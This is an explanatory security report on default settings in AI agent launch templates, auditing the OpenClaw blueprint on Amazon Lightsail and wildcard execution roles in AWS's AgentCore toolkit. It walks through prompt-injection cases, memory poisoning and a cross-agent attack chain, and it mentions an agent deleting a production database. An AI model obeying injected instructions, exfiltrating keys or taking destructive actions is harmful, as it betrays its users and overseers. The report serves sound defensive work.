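# Default settings in AI agent launch templates and the controls they leave out

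## What a launch template decides before the user changes anything

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works in a loop toward a goal, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent can read a mailbox, change a file or run a command, then use the result to pick its next step without waiting for anyone. Writing an agent from scratch takes some skill, so cloud providers and software projects offer launch templates, which are ready-made packages that start one in minutes. They include cloud blueprints, starter toolkits, machine images (stored copies of a configured computer) and the example projects that come with a framework. A framework is a code library, such as LangChain or CrewAI, that supplies the loop and the connections to tools.

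A template's default configuration is the group of settings that apply when the user launches it without changing anything. These settings determine what the agent can access, whether it has to ask before acting, and who can give it instructions. Someone launching an agent for the first time may not know that anyone chose these settings.

### From the click to the first action

The definition of an agent given above expands a one-line version by the programmer Simon Willison. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) adopt his version in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, a security study of open-source agents. In their account, a tool is an executable program with a defined set of arguments, such as one that writes a file, searches the web, sends an email or runs a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The model emits a structured request, and the runtime,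 the ordinary code around the model, parses it and runs the tool, so the model never accesses the disk or the network directly. Agents usually ship with a core set of tools, and users can add others by connecting servers that provide them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

A user can launch an agent from a template in a cloud provider's web console. Amazon's console, for example, lists the open-source agent OpenClaw. When the user presses the launch button, the provider copies a disk image onto a new virtual machine, gives the machine a network address and applies whatever firewall rules the template contains. It may also attach an execution role, the cloud identity under which the agent runs. A start-up script then launches the runtime, which reads a settings file, loads the tools and opens a gateway, the component that receives messages. The user connects a model account and, for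 the agent to be of much use, provides logins for email, calendars or other services. Agents like OpenClaw also ask a few questions about the name and manner they should adopt.

Then the first message arrives, which in Pirch and colleagues' example is "Document the weather forecast for next week in a spreadsheet." The gateway checks whether the sender is allowed to message the agent. The runtime gathers the chat history, the stored memory (here, the user's location) and descriptions of the available tools, and sends them to the model with the request. The model generates a call to a weather service. The runtime executes the call, adds the forecast to the list of messages and sends the list back to the model, which then generates a call to create a file. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is finished or the maximum number of steps is reached.

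By that point the agent has contacted an outside server and written to a disk. The user didn't approve either action separately, though neither matters much in this example. A request to delete the disk's contents would have gone through the same way.

### What the template fixes, and what "unset" means

A template settles at least nine matters, whether or not its author thought about each of them.

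| Setting | What it fixes | What leaving it unset usually means |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | The account or execution role behind the agent, and what that identity can read, change and call | The agent has all the rights of the account that started it |
| Tools | The functions the model can request | Every tool in the package is available |
| Where commands run | A sandbox (an isolated environment) or the machine itself | The machine itself, with its files and saved logins in reach |
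| Approval gates | The actions that must wait for a person | Nothing waits |
| Who may reach the agent | The addresses it listens on and the senders it accepts | Anyone who can reach the address or chat channel can instruct it |
| What the agent may contact | Egress control: limits on outside addresses | Any address on the internet |
| Secrets | Where keys and passwords lie | Plain text in a settings file that the agent's own commands can read |
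| Logs | Which actions leave a record, and who can alter it | A local file that the agent can edit, or no record of tool calls |
| Spending and running time | Caps on steps, hours and money | The agent works until the model stops or an account limit intervenes |

The right-hand column describes the usual case, though some products differ. These defaults follow from how ordinary computers work. A program inherits the rights of the account that starts it, and a machine with an internet connection can generally connect to any address. Sandboxes, approval gates and egress controls restrict this access, but only if someone configures them.

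A cloud role with no permissions can do nothing, so the template's author has to grant some before the agent will run. The risk depends on how broad those permissions are. A wildcard permission, written with an asterisk, covers all resources of a kind, so the author doesn't have to find out which ones the agent needs.

The effect of each setting in the table also depends on the others. An agent that never asks for approval can do little damage inside a sandbox with no network and no secrets, but on the host machine, under an administrator's account, it can change anything the administrator can. An agent's blast radius is the harm it can still do, by error or after compromise, with all the enforced controls in place.

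### Errors and injected instructions meet the same permissions

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, describes an assistant that handles a person's email and receives a message beginning "Assistant: forward". This command to the software arrives by the same route as any other mail.

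The attack works because the runtime puts everything into one sequence of text. Pirch and colleagues found that all four OpenClaw-type agents they examined fed trusted and untrusted material into a shared context. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that models do not inherently distinguish data from instructions, and suggests treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* explains that in a confused-deputy attack, someone with few privileges gets a more privileged component to act for them. Developers are trying to detect injected text and train models to ignore it, but ITPro also reports the warning that a complete fix may never come.

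Permissions that let an attacker do harm also let the model do harm by mistake. Suppose the email assistant can read, send and delete messages. Its user asks it to clear out old newsletters, and the model mistakes an invoice for one and requests its deletion. Now suppose instead that a stranger emails an instruction to delete the invoice, and the model makes the same request. The runtime deletes the invoice in both cases because it checks only whether the agent may delete mail, not why the model made the request.

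OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, defines excessive agency in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* as the weakness that lets damaging actions happen "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". Possible triggers include invented output and prompt injection. The entry lists three root causes: too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. A template can supply all three at first launch. An attacker will look for the most harmful request the permissions allow, while a mistake may affect something trivial. The trigger therefore changes the odds of serious harm, but the permissions set the same upper limit in both cases.

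Only enforced controls lower that limit. Many agents start with text files that tell the model how to behave, often including security advice. Pirch and colleagues point out that these files guide the model's output but enforce nothing, so later text can override them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 5 of 14 policy layers relied on the model to obey its own prompt.

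Software can enforce a rule at different levels, and some are easier to bypass than others. Wang and colleagues rank checks inside the application as the weakest, since an ordinary bug or a successful injection can defeat them. Bypassing an operating-system sandbox requires a flaw in the operating system, and bypassing a container or virtual machine requires escaping it. Permissions that the cloud platform enforces are the hardest to bypass. Two templates described as having "restricted file access" can therefore offer very different protection.

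### Two rules from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for computer security, two of which bear directly on defaults.

The principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should deny access unless it has been explicitly permitted. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for the rule because it makes mistakes easier to notice. If a designer forgets to grant a permission, something legitimate fails and a user complains, but nobody notices a forgotten prohibition because everything still works. Most of the settings in the right-hand column of the table are forgotten prohibitions, which may help explain why a template can be launched many times before anyone questions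 it.

Least privilege is the rule that a program holds only the permissions its task needs. Two terms in Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary also correspond to settings in agent templates. "Confinement" means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them, which is the purpose of egress control. A "prescript" is a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which allows for human judgment much as an approval gate does.

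Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. Wang and colleagues argue that a user cannot list in advance every permission an agent will need, because new sub-goals arise as it works. The developer of a general-purpose template knows even less, because there is no task yet when the template is packaged. The developer can grant broad permissions and hope that users trim them, or grant few and let users add more. The principle of fail-safe defaults favours granting few, but the agent can then do rather little at first launch, which gives vendors who advertise a working agent in minutes an obvious reason to avoid this approach.

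### Controls that rise with autonomy

How strict the controls should be depends on what the agent does. *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), sorts agents into four scopes on this basis. It was published on 21 November 2025, according to AWS News (2025), a site that summarises the company's posts. The matrix separates agency, the range of actions a system may take, from autonomy, how far it may act without a person's approval. An agent with many powers that must ask before using each one has high agency and low autonomy. Both increase from one scope to the next, and AWS illustrates all four with the example of booking a meeting.

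| Scope | What the agent may do | Booking a meeting | Some of the controls AWS asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Read, along fixed steps that a person starts | Finds free times; the user does the booking | Read-only permissions, process isolation, time and resource limits for each step |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Make changes once a person approves them | Suggests a time and sends the invitation after the user agrees | Multi-factor login for approvers, approvals that expire, a log of each decision |
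| 3. Supervised agency | Finish a task alone after a person starts it | Picks the best slot and books it | Clear boundaries from the outset, sandboxed tool calls, live monitoring, automatic kill switches |
| 4. Full agency | Start its own tasks in response to events or conditions | Sees in a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet, and books the slot | Continuous identity checks, anomaly detection, automated containment, a tamper-proof human override |

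On its standing page for the matrix, AWS adds resource quotas and circuit breakers, which stop a runaway process. AWS also says that people at the higher scopes approve fewer actions but do more auditing and run more complex controls, so they don't have less to do.

One or two settings can move a template up this scale. An agent that asks before every change belongs in Scope 2, and the same agent with the same tools belongs in Scope 3 once the approval gate is off. If it also has a timer that starts it every morning to look for work, a feature of OpenClaw-style agents, it comes close to the description of Scope 4. The user can make each change in a moment, or the template's author may have already made it. The monitoring, containment and override that AWS expects at the higher scopes take much more work to set up, and turning off the approval gate does not add them.

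AWS wrote the matrix for organisations planning a deployment. It does not specify what a template should contain on delivery, but AWS advises organisations to start in Scope 1 or 2 and move up as they gain experience. AWS's post *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, which summarises the company's response to a January 2026 request for information from a US standards agency, says that organisations should extend autonomy based on demonstrated performance and not grant it by default. The post also places the decisive controls outside the model, where manipulating the model cannot switch them off.

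AWS has a commercial interest in the advice because it sells Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service it presents as an implementation of these ideas. It also concedes that people who must approve every action soon approve by reflex, which is a problem for any cautious default. It recommends reserving approval for high-consequence operations, but someone must first decide which operations those are.

### Open, partial, closed and tiered defaults

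Most agent products have some controls. Of the 21 systems in Wang and colleagues' survey, 16 let users limit what the agent can touch, 15 can pause for approval and 14 support written policies. These counts are approximate because the survey relied on public documentation and one researcher classified most of the material, with spot-checks by a second. They also show only that a control exists, not whether it is on at first launch. Wang and colleagues use the term "default stance" for what a system does before any user configuration.

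An open default lets the agent take any action unless the user restricts it. A partial default allows common actions and restricts dangerous ones, for example by allowing file edits but asking before shell commands. A closed default denies everything until the user configures it. According to the source, a closed default is the safest and takes the most work to set up.

The paper also attributes every public incident in its collection to open defaults, including the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the paper elsewhere uses the same deletion to illustrate permissions that widen gradually during use, which is a different fault from a boundary missing at launch.

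"Closed" also has to be read more loosely than the paper defines it. An agent that could do nothing would be useless, and the paper counts OpenAI's Codex as closed although it runs operations inside its sandbox without asking. In practice, a closed default permits only a narrow set of actions.

Their remaining class is the tiered default, in which different layers of one system have different defaults. OpenClaw, by their account, denies tools at the agent level but allows those inside its sandbox. Such mixed defaults are probably common, given how many separate settings a template fixes. A template can require approval for every shell command and still let the agent contact any address on the internet. Calling that template "partial" would hide the fact that its network access is unrestricted.

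## A one-click agent examined: OpenClaw on Amazon Lightsail

The OpenClaw template on Amazon Lightsail has mixed defaults of this kind. AWS, OpenClaw's developers and an outside auditor have all described its settings, so readers can compare what AWS promised with what a new user received.

AWS's *Introducing OpenClaw on Amazon Lightsail to run your autonomous private AI agents* describes OpenClaw as an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers. Users give it instructions through a browser or a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and it can manage email, browse the web and organise files. According to InfoQ's *AWS Launches Managed Openclaw on Lightsail amid Critical Security Vulnerabilities*, Peter Steinberger created it as Clawdbot in November 2025, and it changed its name twice before the end of January. On 4 March 2026, AWS added an OpenClaw blueprint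 to Lightsail, its simplified service for renting virtual servers.

A serious flaw in OpenClaw had become public a month earlier. Clicking a crafted link sent a user's access token to the attacker, who could then change the agent's security settings and run commands on its machine. InfoQ reports that the flaw affected versions before 2026.1.29. AWS's first blueprint contained version 2026.2.17, so it was not affected.

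### What AWS promised

AWS's *Amazon Lightsail now offers OpenClaw, a private self-hosted AI assistant* (2026) says that every instance comes with security controls that are "pre-configured and ready to use", and names four. Sandboxing isolates each agent session. HTTPS encrypts the connection to the dashboard, the web page where the user runs the agent. Device pairing admits only browsers and other devices the user has approved. Automatic snapshots continuously back up the configuration.

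The claim about snapshots conflicts with AWS's own instructions. *Get started with OpenClaw on Lightsail* lists making a snapshot as an optional last step, and Lightsail keeps seven daily copies only if the user enables automatic snapshots. Stakpak, which makes an agent for running servers, has a deployment guide for the first blueprint that includes a command to enable them. By both accounts, a user who changes nothing has no backup.

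### The launch, step by step

The user opens the Lightsail console, chooses a region, selects the OpenClaw blueprint and a server size, and presses "Create instance". The server is running a few minutes later. None of the steps in AWS's guide up to this point concerns what the agent is allowed to do.

Next, the user opens a terminal on the server through SSH, the standard protocol for running commands on a remote computer. The welcome message contains the dashboard's address and an access token, which works as the agent's password. The user pastes the token into the dashboard, returns to the terminal and approves the pairing with three keystrokes.

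The agent still needs access to a model, so the user copies a script from the console and runs it in CloudShell, a terminal for the whole AWS account. The script creates an execution role that lets the instance call models through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's model service, and subscribe to third-party models. The default model is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic requires a short form the first time an account uses one of its models. After that, the user can start chatting and can optionally connect a messaging app.

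### What the first inspection found

Soon after the release, Gerardo Castro Arica went through this launch and described it in *I Deployed OpenClaw on AWS and Here's What I Found*. He is a cloud security engineer and an AWS Security Hero, a title AWS gives to experts in its user community.

Castro Arica found ports 22 (SSH), 80 and 443 (both web traffic) open to every address on the internet. Logging in over SSH still requires a private key, and using the dashboard requires the token and an approved device. But an attacker who knows of a flaw in the SSH or web server can try to exploit it from anywhere. Castro Arica limited all three ports to his own address.

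Stakpak's guide disagrees about port 22. It says that the first blueprint restricts the port to Lightsail's browser-based terminal, so users have to open it before connecting from their own machines. The two accounts may describe different ways of launching the instance, or AWS may have changed the rule after one of them was written. The web ports are less in doubt, since AWS's *Firewall rules reference for Lightsail instances* notes that some instances open 80 and 443 to all addresses by default. Users can check their own instance with Lightsail's `get-instance-port-states` command.

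The server also had 44 updates waiting, 31 of them security updates, including one for the kernel (the core of the operating system). The sandbox is a Docker container, which shares the kernel of the machine it runs on, so a kernel flaw can let a command escape the sandbox. Installing the updates took one line of commands and a restart, but the user had to know to do it.

OpenClaw then displayed five security settings. File and folder protection was "Protected", and remote control of the browser was "Disabled". The setting for where commands run was "Not set", which left them in the sandbox. Shell command approval was "Unrestricted". The access token had never been rotated, as expected on a server a few minutes old. The weakness was that the first image left every later replacement of the token to the user.

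Castro Arica also objected that the dashboard displayed the token in plain text, where a screenshot could capture it. In its launch post, AWS advises users never to expose the gateway to the open internet and to keep the token out of the configuration file. The blueprint only partly follows this advice. The gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, but a web server on the public address forwards traffic to it, and Castro Arica later found the token in OpenClaw's configuration file.

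### Unrestricted commands inside and outside the sandbox

The effect of "unrestricted" shell approval, which sounds like the worst of the five settings, depends on where commands run. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise a stranger's message. The message contains an instruction to find the agent's saved keys and send them to an outside address, and the model follows the instruction.

With the shipped settings, the runtime runs the model's requested command without asking the user, but does so inside the container, which has its own files. The command doesn't find the keys because they are on the host, the server outside the container. It couldn't send them anyway, since the container has no internet access. The attacker can interfere with whatever is in the container and may be able to distort the summary, but can do little else.

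If the user has moved execution to the host, the command runs on the server itself, again without prompting the user. It can read the configuration file with the gateway token and the folder where OpenClaw keeps the credentials for connected messaging apps. It can also use the instance's execution role. The server has an ordinary internet connection, so the command can send all of this to the attacker.

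The model makes the same mistake in both cases, and no approval gate stops it. Castro Arica therefore rates host execution with unrestricted approval as critical but recommends leaving the sandbox setting as it is.

OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* explains that approvals apply to commands on a real host, so the "Unrestricted" setting has little effect while everything stays in the sandbox. On the host, commands run without approval unless the user tightens the default, which OpenClaw calls "YOLO mode". The edition for version 2026.5.7 adds that the automatic setting runs commands in the sandbox when one is available and on the host otherwise. Under that rule, turning off the sandbox also lets commands run on the host without approval, even if the user never changed the approval setting.

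Users have a reason to turn the sandbox off. AWS says that without looser permissions it works "primarily as a basic chatbot with limited capabilities", and gives web scraping and file management as examples of tools that need more access. These are close to the web browsing and file organising that AWS advertised at launch, so the default configuration is fairly safe partly because it restricts some of the product's intended uses.

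For users who want those functions, AWS's guide gives three commands that move execution to the host, turn off permission prompts and set the security level to "full". Castro Arica rates this combination as critical. OpenClaw also supports an intermediate setup, in which commands run on the host but the agent must ask before using any that aren't on an approved list. AWS warns that its commands greatly reduce isolation and tells readers to use them only if they trust their tools. This advice addresses malicious tools but not prompt injection, which can happen when an agent uses a trustworthy tool to open a hostile web page.

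### Skills, senders and logs

In *I Kept Auditing OpenClaw on AWS Lightsail*, Castro Arica went through the rest of the dashboard. OpenClaw came with 53 skills, which are add-ons for particular jobs such as sending email. The main agent had 50 of them enabled, and the user had to switch off any they didn't want. Castro Arica sees this as least privilege in reverse, because an agent that only answers questions about documents doesn't need to send email.

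He also reported that the screen for connecting a messaging app had no field for approved senders, and concluded that OpenClaw had no built-in way to restrict who in a Telegram group could instruct the agent. He may well be right about the screen, but his conclusion is too broad, because Stakpak's guide to the first blueprint shows how to set an allowlist for Telegram groups from the command line. The guide also says the messaging plugins are off until the user enables them, so a new instance doesn't accept messages from any of these apps.

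The logs existed only on the server, so if an agent could run commands there, an attacker who controlled it could edit or delete the record of its actions. Castro Arica inferred this from where the files were stored. He also reasoned that an attacker with the token could schedule recurring jobs to keep access to the server. He tested neither possibility, and he said he had yet to test prompt injection, false entries in the agent's memory, and the passing of permissions from one agent to another.

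### What he then executed

In *OpenClaw on AWS Lightsail*, Castro Arica describes tests he ran on 14 and 15 April 2026 on a fresh instance, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model. The instance started on OpenClaw 2026.3.23, and he updated it to 2026.4.14 during the session.

To test prompt injection, Castro Arica built a web page with harmless visible text and a hidden instruction. With the sandbox on, the agent tried to reach the network three times and failed. After he turned the sandbox off, the agent fetched the page, but the fetching tool discarded the hidden text, so the model never received the instruction. He then tried a visible instruction, and finally pasted the page's full source into the chat. The model did not follow the instruction in either case. No injection succeeded, which he attributes to the model, not to OpenClaw or the blueprint. He acknowledges that he tried only basic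 techniques on one model.

He concludes that injection through a fetched page is possible only after someone turns off the sandbox. This fits his test, but hostile text can also reach the model without a fetch, as it did when he pasted the page into the chat. A message in a connected group could also carry it. In these cases the sandbox limits what the model can do if it follows the instructions in the text, but does not stop the text from reaching it.

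OpenClaw keeps its long-term memory in a plain text file. Castro Arica tried three times to plant false information there through the chat, and the model refused each time. He then wrote a false administrator address and security policy directly into the file over SSH. A new session read the entry, but the model declined to act on it. The test confirms that OpenClaw doesn't check who wrote its memory. However, anyone who can edit files over SSH can already change the agent's settings, so this route gives an attacker little additional power.

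To test permissions, Castro Arica asked the agent to start a second agent and list its tools. The second agent had 14, including command execution and file writing, but could not start further agents. He counts the finding as confirmed. But his original concern, that a restricted agent could escape its limits by delegating to a less restricted one, is still an inference because the test didn't include two agents with different limits.

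The clearest result came from scheduling. Castro Arica asked in the chat for a job that would write a line to a file every minute, and the agent created it without asking for confirmation. Two minutes later the file was on the host with three lines in it, so one chat message can set up work that continues unattended. The test doesn't show whether scheduled jobs escape the default sandbox, because he had turned the sandbox off for the injection test and doesn't report turning it back on.

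The default model setting also caused a problem, because it can route requests to several AWS regions and his organisation had a policy that blocked some of them. To get an answer from the agent, he had to exempt two Bedrock actions from that policy for everyone in the account, so a default in the template led him to loosen a control outside it.

Castro Arica argues that existing frameworks miss the connection between infrastructure and application. A server reviewer might treat the sandbox switch as an operational detail, and an agent reviewer might list prompt injection as a risk without checking whether the sandbox contains it. His tests support the point fairly well, since the same request to fetch a page failed or succeeded depending on one line of configuration.

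Castro Arica's use of AWS's scoping matrix is less convincing. He places the blueprint in Scope 4, full agency, because it ships with host execution and unrestricted approval. This contradicts his first inspection, which found the sandbox as the default. The matrix also treats sandboxing as a control, so a missing sandbox wouldn't by itself raise the scope. The shipped agent fits Scope 3, and scheduled jobs would bring it close to Scope 4. His stronger point is that the blueprint configures none of the extra controls AWS expects at Scope 4. Those controls matter because a user can reach that scope with a single chat message.

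### What has changed since March

The main change is that the access token is now replaced daily. Starting with OpenClaw 2026.3.2, the blueprint includes a newer version of the set-up service on each instance, which replaces the token at 3:00 UTC. AWS says the version of the service depends on when the user created the instance, so users may still need to replace tokens manually on instances from the first weeks. Each replacement also disconnects every paired browser, and the user has to pair them again through the terminal. AWS explains how to turn off automatic replacement, and some users will probably do so to avoid pairing their browsers every day.

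In April, Castro Arica found that the welcome message and the configuration file still contained the token in plain text. Daily rotation limits how long a stolen token works, but an attacker can do a lot in a day. He also found that every approved device received full administrative rights, with no read-only option.

OpenClaw's own releases changed other defaults. Version 2026.3.23 had 5 skills active. After the update to 2026.4.14, all 52 were enabled, although only 7 had the software they needed to run. This suggests that the 50 enabled skills he counted earlier also overstated what the agent could do. The newer version added a field for approved senders but didn't explain the required format on the screen, so a user who enters a Telegram username instead of a numeric ID may believe a restriction is active when it isn't. It also added a button for exporting logs, but the originals still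 disappear when the server restarts, and sending them to AWS's logging service requires a separate user with its own access keys.

Castro Arica counted 47 security updates still pending on the new instance at first boot, though he used a different command from the one that produced the earlier figure of 31. He highlights three flaws in the SSH software, but each depends on a particular option being in use, and he doesn't show that the blueprint uses any of those options. He also found no mechanism for automatic updates. The dashboard has an "Update" button for OpenClaw itself, but AWS warns that it doesn't work on Lightsail because the dashboard lacks the necessary privileges.

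AWS and Castro Arica give conflicting accounts of HTTPS. AWS says that each instance automatically receives a certificate from Let's Encrypt, a public authority that browsers trust. Castro Arica found a self-signed certificate in the web server's configuration, which would encrypt traffic but cause browsers to warn that they can't verify the site. The certificate he found may have been a placeholder, or the automatic step may have failed on his instance.

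The table lists each setting at launch and the latest dated evidence for it. The evidence comes from Castro Arica's April session, OpenClaw's documentation for version 2026.5.7 and AWS's guide as of 26 May 2026. AWS may have changed the image since then.

| Setting | Shipped value, March 2026 | Consequence | Latest known value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where commands run | Sandbox | Commands can't reach the host's files or the internet | Sandbox (May) |
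| Shell command approval | Unrestricted | No prompt before a command if execution moves to the host | No approval on the host by default (2026.5.7) |
| File protection and remote browser control | Protected; disabled | Both start in the safer state | No later evidence |
| Access token | Manual rotation only | A stolen token works until the user replaces it | Daily rotation on newer images (May); still in plain text (April) |
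| Ports 80 and 443 | Open to any address | Anyone can reach the web server in front of the gateway | No later evidence |
| Port 22 | Open to any address, per Castro Arica; browser terminal only, per Stakpak | If open, anyone can try to connect to the SSH server | Unresolved |
| IPv6 | On, with no option in the launch screens to disable it | Firewall rules written only for IPv4 may miss this traffic | No later evidence |
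| Security updates | 31 pending | Known flaws remain until the user installs the updates | 47 pending at first boot (April) |
| HTTPS certificate | Let's Encrypt, per Stakpak | Browsers can verify the dashboard's address | Let's Encrypt, per AWS (May); self-signed, per Castro Arica (April) |
| Skills | 50 of 53 enabled | The agent may have functions the user doesn't need | 52 enabled, 7 usable (2026.4.14) |
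| Messaging apps | Plugins off; sender allowlist through the command line | No outside senders until the user connects an app | Sender field in the dashboard (2026.4.14) |
| Logs | On the server only | An attacker with host access can alter them | Export button added; originals still local (2026.4.14) |
| Automatic snapshots | Off until the user enables them | No backup to restore after a mistake or attack | Off until the user enables them (May) |

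## Cloud identities created automatically with broad permissions

The script that sets up OpenClaw on Lightsail creates an execution role for calling models and subscribing to new ones. An agent that works with a company's data needs broader permissions, and some toolkits create its role without asking which data it will use. Researchers found that in two such products, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine, an attacker who took over one agent could use its automatically created identity to reach resources well beyond what its task required.

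### How to read a permission statement

A program in the cloud reads a file or starts a server by sending the platform a request. The platform checks which identity sent the request and whether that identity has permission. On AWS, an agent's identity is its execution role. AWS supplies temporary credentials for this role to the environment where the agent runs. Any code there can use them, including code an attacker tricks the agent into running.

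A role has a trust policy and a permissions policy. The trust policy specifies who may take on the role, which for AgentCore is the AgentCore service acting for the same account. This keeps outsiders from taking on the role, but once an attacker controls an agent that already has it, only the permissions policy limits the damage.

A permissions policy is a list of statements. Each one gives an effect (usually "Allow"), one or more actions, and the resources on which the role may perform them. AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, part of the documentation for the AgentCore starter toolkit, contains two versions of the same statement. Both let an agent download container images, the packaged programs from which a cloud platform starts agents and other software. The standard version applies to this resource:

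`arn:aws:ecr:region:accountId:repository/*`

The version that AWS recommends for production applies to this one:

`arn:aws:ecr:region:accountId:repository/bedrock-agentcore-your-agent-name`

Each line lists, in order, AWS, the image registry (ECR), a region, an account and the resource type "repository", and the two lines differ only in the ending. The asterisk matches every repository in that region of the account, including any created later. The actions are identical in both versions, so a reviewer who checked only the actions, and not the resources they apply to, would see no difference.

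Asterisks matter when they match other people's data or programs, but some are harmless. Logging in to the image registry doesn't involve a particular repository, so a sample in AWS's *Security and access controls* uses an asterisk for that action, though it otherwise names a single repository. A condition can also narrow a statement that has an asterisk. For example, the standard AgentCore role may publish performance figures on any resource, but only under the label "bedrock-agentcore".

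### Four wildcards in the AgentCore starter toolkit

AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents, and its starter toolkit is a command-line program that packages a developer's code and deploys it there. The toolkit sets up a runtime for the agent, a repository for its container image and a memory store for its conversations. If the developer doesn't name an execution role, the toolkit creates one.

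Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the permissions in this automatic role. The toolkit derives the role's name from the agent's name, so each agent gets its own role. But wildcard permissions in these roles give each agent access to the other agents' resources.

The role could read and write records in every memory store in the account. A memory store contains recent conversations and longer-term information about users, so one agent could read what people had told another. It could also add false entries, which the other agent would later treat as its own memory. The attacker first needed the store's identifier, which ends in a string of random-looking characters.

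The role could also invoke every code interpreter in the account. An interpreter is a separate environment where an agent runs code it has just written. It has its own execution role, so the code runs with the interpreter's permissions, not the agent's. An agent with no access to a sales database could therefore look for an interpreter that has access and run its code there. This is the confused-deputy problem again, and it helps an attacker only if the account contains an interpreter with more permissions than the agent.

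A third wildcard let the agent download any container image in the account's registry, including images of software unrelated to agents. Images contain program code and often configuration files, and Unit 42 considers this perhaps its most critical finding.

Finally, the role could start any other agent's runtime and send it instructions. The second agent would then work with its own tools and permissions, which might be much broader than the first agent's. For example, an agent that answers customers' questions could instruct one that issues refunds.

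### From a downloaded image to another agent's memory

Together, the permissions give an attacker more access than each does alone. Suppose an attacker controls a support agent and wants the conversations of a finance agent in the same account. The support agent has permission to read the finance agent's memory, but the attacker needs the memory's identifier and is unlikely to guess it. However, the support agent can also download the finance agent's image. When Unit 42 inspected an image obtained this way, it found the memory identifier in a configuration file. With the identifier, the attacker can read the finance agent's conversations or add to them.

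The image and memory permissions pose a greater risk together than either does alone. A reviewer considering them separately might reasonably have seen the image permission as a risk to source code, and the memory permission as tolerable because nobody could guess the identifiers.

Unit 42 shows the downloaded image and the identifier inside it, but for interpreters and runtimes it relies mainly on the policy's text. Torkura (2026), in *AgentCore or AgentSore*, later carried out all four kinds of access in a test account. He is a co-founder of Mitigant, which sells simulated cloud attacks. His test created an attacking agent and a victim in one account and gave the attacker the toolkit's role. The attack itself took less than a minute. A single request returned the victim's conversation history, which included revenue figures and passwords for other services, all presumably invented for the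 test. The attacker also planted an instruction in the victim's memory. Torkura explains that AgentCore turns such entries into long-term records, so the instruction can affect later sessions.

In both studies, the researchers controlled the first agent from the start, so neither shows how an attacker would take it over. The results therefore measure the blast radius of a takeover but not how often one happens.

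The owner might not notice the attack either. Torkura found that, by default, AWS's audit log doesn't record when an agent reads or writes memory, uses an interpreter or invokes another agent. Users can turn this recording on with extra effort, but the log still hides the contents of each request, so an owner could learn that one agent had written to another's memory without learning what it wrote.

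The toolkit's documentation made the whole role hard to see. The policy AWS published there in June 2026 includes the wildcard for images but has no statements about memory, interpreters or other agents' runtimes. The toolkit may add those statements for some configurations, or AWS may have trimmed the role after Unit 42's report. The second explanation fits poorly with Torkura's article from the same month, which describes all four wildcards as part of the role the toolkit ships.

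### One compromised agent in an account of twelve

A hypothetical example shows how much the last part of a permission statement matters. Suppose an attacker takes over one of 12 agents that a company runs in a single AWS account. Each agent has its own runtime and memory store. The account also has 3 code interpreters and 30 image repositories, 12 belonging to the agents and 18 to unrelated software.

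The toolkit's role gives the agent wildcard permissions for all four types of resource. A role with named permissions would limit it to its own image, its own memory store and the one interpreter it needs, and would not let it invoke other agents, which it has no reason to do.

| Resource | In the account | Within reach under wildcards | Within reach under named permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image repositories | 30 | 30 | 1 |
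| Memory stores | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Agent runtimes | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Code interpreters | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 57 | 57 | 3 |

The agent can reach all 12 memory stores because the images contain their identifiers. If the company restricted only the image permission, the agent would still have permission to read all 12 stores but would lack the identifiers for 11 of them. An identifier leaked elsewhere, such as in a log file, would then expose that store. Restricting the memory permission prevents the agent from reading the other 11 stores even if every identifier becomes public.

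The totals count all resources equally, although some matter more than others. Suppose that one of the interpreters can read payment records and that 2 of the 12 agents use it for their work. An attacker can reach the records by taking over any of the 12 agents under wildcard permissions, but has to take over one of those 2 under named permissions. If every agent is equally likely to be the one compromised, the chance that a takeover exposes the records falls from 100% to about 17%. The remaining risk comes from the 2 agents that need access to the records for their work.

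Permission to invoke other agents adds indirect routes to records. Each of the 12 agents could call the other 11, which makes 132 possible pairings. The wildcard allows all of them, though the company may need only 5. If one of those 5 lets the support agent pass work to a payments agent, an attacker who controls the support agent may be able to persuade the payments agent to fetch records. Three of the 12 agents (25%) then offer a possible route to the records. With named permissions, the company can count such routes, but someone first has to work out which ones it needs.

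### AWS answered with a warning

Unit 42 reported its findings to AWS on 17 November 2025. AWS replied the next day that it was investigating, asked for more details on 14 December and sent clarifications on 28 January 2026. AWS told Unit 42 that the automatic roles have a "flat permission structure", don't follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". It also added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing, and advised customers to write their own for production.

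In its reply, AWS didn't dispute what the role allowed, so the facts are fairly well settled. Unit 42's presentation calls for more caution, because Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products that detect agents with excessive permissions, and its article advertises several of them. Its name for the attack, "Agent God Mode", is an overstatement, since none of the policy statements it describes would let an agent create new users or change its own permissions. An agent could get that kind of power only indirectly, by finding a code interpreter or another agent that already had it.

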